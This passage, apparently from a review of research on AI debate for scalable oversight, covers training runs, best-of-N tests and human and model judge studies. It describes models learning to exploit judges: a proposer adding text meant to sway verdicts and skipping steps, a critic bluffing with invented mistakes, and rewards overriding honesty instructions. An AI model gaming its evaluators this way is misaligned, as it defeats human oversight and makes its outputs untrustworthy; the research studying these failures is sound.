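| | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Average reward | MCC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 63 of 70 | 9 of 30 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Later | 69 of 70 | 24 of 30 | 0.93 | 0.33 |

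The reward rises by 0.21 although the solutions are no better. The same pattern appeared in the runs without a critic, where MCC fell steadily. With debate, MCC took much longer to decline.

Without a critic, Alice learned to sound authoritative, skip steps and add text meant to influence the verdict directly. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of solutions contained such text. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With debate, Alice still took shortcuts but didn't develop most of these habits. Bob often correctly pointed out steps she had skipped. He also quibbled about the wording of problems, but these quibbles rarely won him a majority of the verdicts.

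Bob's instructions made no lasting difference. In one version, the researchers told him to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions. He often did so early in training but almost never by the end, because conceding earned him no reward. Rewards also overrode instructions when the researchers told Alice to give wrong answers. She obeyed at first, then learned to ignore the instruction and reached about the same peak accuracy as before. Kenton and colleagues call this a mild test, because an instruction is easier to unlearn than a tendency acquired in training.

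### A limit of 150 words

These results depended on limiting the length of Bob's critiques. In early experiments without a limit, his critiques grew longer, he won on almost every problem, and Alice's accuracy collapsed. The judge tended to favour long critiques whether or not they were right. Kenton and colleagues then tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words, with a penalty for going over, but left his private reasoning unlimited. All three limits worked, though at 150 words Bob became more aggressive and occasionally dominated.

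The researchers now think debate training will probably teach players to fool the judge unless the rules restrict them. Bob has an advantage because he can tailor his critique to Alice's solution, whereas she has to prepare for any critique. Limiting his critique to 150 words stops him from overwhelming the judge, but it could also stop him from exposing a real flaw, since a subtle mistake may take longer to explain. Nobody has shown that a similar limit would work for research plans or long computer programs, where a useful objection may need much more space.

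Kenton and colleagues also tested a weakened judge, which couldn't reason before its verdict and had to answer in fewer than 50 words. With this judge, Bob bluffed most of the time, often inventing mistakes. Letting Alice reply made the weakened judge more reliable and raised her accuracy almost to the level she reached with the normal judge without a reply. The normal judge gained nothing from the extra turn. This may help explain why rebuttals didn't help the judges in Elasky and colleagues' study, where the critics had no reason to bluff. The weakened judge's debates were still unpleasant to read, because Alice answered Bob's bluffs with accusations and emphatic language.

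Other ways of helping the judge failed. Showing it two solutions and asking for the better one led to faster reward hacking, and making Alice write in short numbered steps lowered her peak accuracy. The researchers also trained Bob separately, using the true answers. He learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones quite well but was slow to learn to convince the judge. A better critic may therefore achieve little if the judge is too inconsistent, or too fixed in its verdict, to recognise a good point.

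### Best-of-N as a stand-in

Wells and colleagues estimated that one small training run costs about $250, so testing several settings with several repeats each costs thousands of dollars. Arcadia Alignment therefore tested whether best-of-N selection, which picks the highest-scoring of several attempts, could predict what training would do.

For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of every solution and 20 replies to every critique. This took about 52,500 calls and cost about $500 per question, which is cheap only compared with training a model of that size. A weaker judge scored the results. The researchers could then vary how strictly they selected solutions and critiques, and measure how often the chosen solution was correct.

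Suppose the judge scores two solutions after three different critiques of each (invented figures):

| | First critique | Second critique | Third critique | Average | Lowest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Solution X | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.3 |
| Solution Y | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.63 | 0.6 |

X has the higher expected score against an ordinary critic, but Y does better against a critic who always finds the most damaging objection. Selecting strong critiques improves the choice of solution if the third critique of X exposes a real mistake, but makes it worse if that critique is a false objection that the judge believes.

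Selecting solutions to programming problems by the judge's score alone led to overfitting, in which the judge approved more solutions but fewer of them were correct. Adding a critic reversed this. Adding a reply from the proposer helped further on programming problems and visual puzzles but hurt on formal proofs. Picking the strongest critiques and replies made almost no difference to accuracy. In a follow-up comment, one of the researchers reported that averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary critiques helped a lot, while choosing the most damaging critique mostly didn't.

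The table compares these results with those of prompted and trained debaters.

| Study | Debaters | Measure | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Elasky and colleagues (2026) | Prompted | Judge's macro-F1 | Better than open consultancy in three of five pairings |
| Kenton and colleagues (2024) | Best-of-4 | Judge accuracy | Better than consultancy, but selection had little effect |
| Khan and colleagues (2024) | Best-of-N | Judge accuracy | Rose with the debaters' ratings |
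| Arcadia Alignment (2026) | Best-of-N | Accuracy of the chosen solution | A critic reduced overfitting, but selecting critiques added almost nothing |
| Radhakrishnan (2023) | Trained, as was the judge | Judge accuracy | 73.1% to 77.7%, with no strong link to debater skill |
| Arnesen and colleagues (2024) | Trained | Judge accuracy | Up 4 points |
| Wells and colleagues (2026) | Trained | Accuracy of the model's solutions | Higher than without a critic, but the critic exploited the judge |
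| Kenton and colleagues (2026) | Trained, with limits on critiques | Accuracy of the model's solutions | Peak of 74.7%, against 72.6% without a critic, and no later fall |

Best-of-N selection produced the same main pattern as training. Judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, both when Khan and colleagues used best-of-N and when Arnesen and colleagues trained the debaters. Arcadia Alignment found with best-of-N that pressure to please a judge lowers accuracy and that a critic counteracts this effect. Kenton and colleagues then confirmed both findings with training.

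But selection revealed little about how badly a critic could behave, because it can't teach a model a new style of critique. It also treats each question separately, so a trick that works on one problem can't spread to others. Kenton and colleagues found evidence that such tricks spread easily. When they trained on only a fifth of the problems, models rewarded using the true answers improved much less on new problems, but models trained against the judge still earned rewards almost as high. This may be because the judge makes the same mistakes on every problem, whereas the mathematics needed differs from problem to problem.

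The two methods also gave different results on whether the critic needs to improve. In Arcadia Alignment's tests, an ordinary prompted critic was enough. In Kenton and colleagues' early training experiments, a frozen critic was no better than none, and they concluded that the critic has to train alongside the proposer. One likely reason for the difference is that a proposer trained for long enough can learn to get past any fixed critic. Arcadia Alignment's tests couldn't show this because they only chose the best of ten or twenty solutions, and Arcadia Alignment had suggested that this selection might be too mild to reveal the benefit of improving the critic. Neither result is firm, since Arcadia Alignment's comes from 28 questions and Kenton and colleagues' comes from preliminary runs.

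### Restraining the critic

A word limit deals with one weakness of one judge. Wells and colleagues suggest penalising a critic when the proposer shows that an objection is false, or having both sides write their final statements at the same time, so that neither has the last word. They don't know whether such changes would produce reliable rules or whether critics would keep finding new loopholes. Carro and colleagues note that several judges might be harder to exploit than one, but researchers have hardly tested this.

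Another option is to train the judge too, as Radhakrishnan did. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues turned this into a training game in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). A model writes either honest solutions to school mathematics problems or deliberately wrong ones that look right, and a smaller model, the verifier, learns to tell them apart. As the verifier gets harder to fool, the honest solutions should become easier to check. The game resembles the one with Merlin and Morgana in the digit experiments. Unlike in a debate, the honest and dishonest sides never answer each other.

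Kirchner and colleagues found a trade-off between making solutions easier to check and getting the most problems right. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tries to avoid it by having one model solve the problem and another, the translator, rewrite the solution so that the verifier can check it. A dishonest translator argues for a wrong answer, and it receives the right answer so that it can avoid it.

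Both games need correct answers to train the verifier, so they can't replace debate on questions nobody can answer. They could still produce a judge that is harder to fool, if what it learns from problems with known answers carries over to other problems.

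## Human judges and model judges compared

In the 2018 proposal, a person judges the debate. Most later experiments use a weaker language model instead, which is much cheaper. In their October 2026 study, Carro and colleagues analysed 507 judgments by people and more than 75,000 by models.

If developers intend to use a model as the judge, experiments with model judges directly test the setup they plan to use. If they intend to rely on people, the model is only a stand-in, which may be right more or less often than a person or make different mistakes. Khan and colleagues found people more accurate than model judges in every format they tried. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* includes simulations in which one model checks another's answers, but warns that these do not estimate how reliable a human checker would be.

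### Ten unfamiliar discoveries

Carro and colleagues chose ten developments that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft, exascale computers and mirror molecules (mirror images of the molecules found in living things). For each one, they wrote a pair of general statements, one true and one false, and ten pairs of more specific statements.

In one example, participants first gave their general belief about whether humans have built reliable supersonic aircraft. They then chose between two accounts of American policy in the 1970s, one in which the government banned supersonic passenger flights and one in which it paid for exploratory research and gave up. After rating their confidence from 0 to 100, they read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose between the accounts again. The researchers aimed for equal numbers of people with true and false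 general beliefs.

Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among the 92 people who read a debate and then answered the same question again (*p* = 0.028). Among the 80 who questioned a single consultant, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The published percentages also show who changed their minds:

| | Right at first | Switched to the wrong answer | Wrong at first | Switched to the right answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
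| Debate | 38 | 4 (11%) | 54 | 19 (35%) |
| Consultancy | 41 | 18 (44%) | 39 | 16 (41%) |

After a debate, people who had been wrong were more than three times as likely to switch answers as people who had been right, whereas after a consultancy both were about equally likely to switch. This is the study's best evidence that debate helped people tell true claims from false ones, and it doesn't depend on where the debate and consultancy groups started.

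The debate group's final accuracy of 57.6%, based on 92 judgments, is compatible with guessing (the 95% interval runs from about 47% to 68%). The group happened to start ten points below the consultancy group, and its final lead of nine points could easily be due to chance. In another condition, 89 people read a debate and then answered a different question on the same topic, and they were right 58.4% of the time. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit carries over, but it wasn't significantly better than guessing either.

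Judges' confidence was more useful after a debate than after a consultancy. Consultancy raised average confidence from 57 to 73 without improving accuracy. In the group that read debates and another that went on to discuss them, 61% of all judgments were right, but this rose to 74% for judgments made with a confidence of at least 75. A developer could therefore train only on confident judgments, but would have to discard many. Raising the threshold to 85 left 28% of the judgments and barely improved accuracy.

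### Starting at 41% and starting at 85%

The same debates had mixed effects on model judges:

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate | Change in the number of errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | −28% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | −37% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | −43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | +6% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | +11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | +43% |
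| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | +90% |

Only the changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma are statistically significant. People gained 16.3 points and GPT-5.2 gained 5.5, but GPT-5.2's errors fell by a larger proportion.

Most of these facts were probably in the models' training data, so a debate could add little to what the models knew but could turn many right answers into wrong ones. If a debate only confused its judges, so that they guessed between two answers, people's accuracy would rise from 41% to 50% and Claude Sonnet 4's would fall from 85% to 50%. Gemma's result looks much like this. The human result doesn't, because people who switched answers mostly switched to the right one, but some of the contrast between people and models comes from their different starting accuracy.

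Carro and colleagues tried to remove this difference by instructing models to hold the true or the false general belief, which brought their starting accuracy down to between 50% and 54%. After a debate, accuracy rose significantly for Gemini 2.5 Pro (from 50.3% to 60.1%) and GPT-4o (from 53.8% to 60.9%). It changed by less than two percentage points for GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4. The paper's title says that weaker AI models do not correct their judgments through debate, which is too strong a claim given that two models improved.

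Being instructed to hold a belief is also different from actually believing it. The models had instructions to answer from the assigned point of view, but to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A judge that stuck to a false belief may just have been following the first instruction. When Claude Sonnet 4 was assigned the false belief, its accuracy fell from 13% to 8%. Carro and colleagues accept that such results may partly reflect conflicting instructions.

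They also acknowledge that several of the judges were not much weaker than Claude Opus 4.5, and that no experts checked the statements. The study is good evidence that a result from one kind of judge may not hold for another, but weaker evidence that people are better suited than models to judging debates.

### Judges who already have a view

Belief bias is the tendency to accept an argument because you already agree with its conclusion. Rahman and colleagues studied it in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, using 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against journal articles. From 650 candidates, they recruited 34 people with mainstream views of the disease and 34 sceptics. Each person judged several claims, some after a debate and some after a consultancy. GPT-4o played the debaters and consultants, who could cite sources. The judges could ask questions over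 three rounds.

| Participants | Debate, before and after | Consultancy, before and after | Final gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% | 15.2 points |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% | 4.7 points (not significant) |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% | 10.1 points |

The paper's abstract gives the gaps of 15.2 and 4.7 points as improvements in accuracy, but debate added only about seven points in both groups. The gap is wider for people with mainstream views because consultancy made them less accurate. When a consultant contradicted a correct answer, only 40% of this group kept it, compared with 61% of sceptics.

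The two groups started out almost equally accurate, so people's general view of COVID-19 barely predicted whether they would misjudge a particular claim. Many claims were quite detailed, such as whether homemade cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical ones, and a person who believes in masks could easily get that wrong. The experiment therefore shows that debate helps people who have strong views, but it isn't a strong test of whether debate corrects false ones. Carro and colleagues' topics provide a better test, because there the general belief strongly affected the first answer. Accuracy among people with the false belief rose from 20% to 44% after a debate, a large gain, but they were still wrong more often than right, and too few people took part for the gain to be statistically significant.

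Real supervisors may also favour an answer because a usually reliable model gave it. Recchia and colleagues studied this problem. In experiments that assign the debaters' sides at random, the judge does not know which answer the model itself would give.

Rahman and colleagues also had models judge the same sessions. GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time after a debate, almost exactly as often as people, but its verdict matched the human one in only 67.9% of cases. These figures imply that GPT-4o was also wrong in slightly under half of the cases that people got wrong. Similar average accuracy therefore does not show that the model is a good substitute for human judges. This matters for training, because a debater rewarded by GPT-4o would learn to exploit GPT-4o's mistakes.

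GPT-4o's accuracy rose to 78.5% when both it and the debaters were given a participant's age, politics and beliefs about COVID-19. These details didn't make the model judge more like the participants, since agreement after a debate was 66.1%, slightly lower than before.

### Votes and discussions

Irving and colleagues suggested in 2018 that majority votes might counter belief bias. The Alignment Project, an international fund for AI safety research, later asked whether it helps to pool several people's ratings, weight them by confidence, or let people talk before they rate. Carro and colleagues tried all three methods.

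To compare votes, the researchers sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three after the experiment, so the members never met. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting votes by confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%, so the gain from debate was the same. After the debate, the weighted vote was right in two more groups than the simple majority.

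A vote magnifies whatever advantage or disadvantage its members have. If three judges are each right with probability *p* and make independent errors, the majority is right with probability

*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*).

This gives 37% at *p* = 0.413 and 61% at *p* = 0.576. A debate that moves people past 50% therefore looks better after a vote.

For the same reason, voting didn't remove belief bias. In groups where most members held the true general belief, accuracy after the debate was 83.3%. In groups where most held the false one, it was 41.7%, no better than the 44% for individuals with the false belief. Each figure comes from only 36 groups, but the pattern is consistent with the arithmetic of majority voting.

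Discussing a debate didn't improve people's accuracy either. In a separate condition, people who had read a debate talked about it in an online chat for three to ten minutes. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the chat and 62.2% after, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71.

Panels of models did worse when they had to agree. Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 49.0% to 44.0% when the researchers required a consensus. Simple votes among three copies reached 53.8% after the debate, which was not a significant change. A good result was very unlikely in this test, because the researchers gave two of the three judges the same belief, which was false in half of the panels.

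### Mistakes that judges share

Asking more judges helps with random errors but not with mistakes that most judges share. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), Irving looks for a protocol that tolerates some shared errors even when no one knows where they are.

Suppose people are wrong about at most 1% of questions. Under the proposed rule, Bob may overwrite the human answers to up to 1% of all questions however he likes. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only with an argument that holds whichever 1% of the answers are wrong. A list of Bob's changes would be far too long to write down, so a saved copy of him, as in cross-examination, decides on each question when it comes up. Researchers would check a random sample of questions to make sure the copy doesn't overwrite too many answers.

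It is unclear which questions the 1% should refer to. People may be wrong about 1% of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters could steer towards questions nobody normally asks, and people could be wrong about most of those. A commenter added that all the questions on one narrow topic may make up less than 1% of the total, so Bob could overwrite them all and Alice could never win.

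There is also no known way to measure the error rate on questions without an answer key. One reply suggests giving larger teams of experts more time to answer a sample. Another option is to raise the allowance until it starts to block useful work and then lower it a little, though the reply describes this as something that "isn't amazing".

Another proposal is to vary the judges. Carro and colleagues cite *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) as arguing that judges' consistent mistakes could let a dishonest debater win, and that a diverse jury might reduce the risk. If three judges each get 20% of questions wrong independently, their majority is wrong about 10% of the time. If they all get the same 20% wrong, the vote doesn't help, and a debater who can steer the debate towards those questions may win almost every time.

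Carro and colleagues' results with mixed panels offer some support. When seven judges drawn from different models, with different demographic profiles, discussed a debate, their accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3% (*p* = 0.006). The accuracy of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. In the panels of copies, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. In the mixed panels, they gave up a right answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time.

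The researchers changed the models and the profiles together, so either could explain the improvement. They didn't test votes among mixed panels, and panels of seven did no better than panels of three. Most importantly, their debaters defended assigned statements and couldn't look for questions on which a jury was weak.

It may also be hard to find judges who differ enough. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that shared weights, data and training methods may make AI systems' work more correlated than people's. That correlation would also weaken a jury of models. Ought's human movie-review judges disagreed widely about the same steps, but they still let through arguments that were missing crucial evidence.

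A jury of people and models might offset some of each group's weaknesses, since GPT-4o avoided about half of the human errors in Rahman and colleagues' study. When Carro and colleagues had people discuss a debate with two models, human accuracy rose only from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could be chance. But those models argued for assigned answers and didn't give their own verdicts, so the result is only weak evidence about how a joint vote would perform.

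In Kenton and colleagues' training runs, where models learned to exploit the judge, all eight verdicts on each solution came from the same model. A more direct test of juries would use verdicts from several different models and measure whether debaters take longer to find a trick that works on most of those models.
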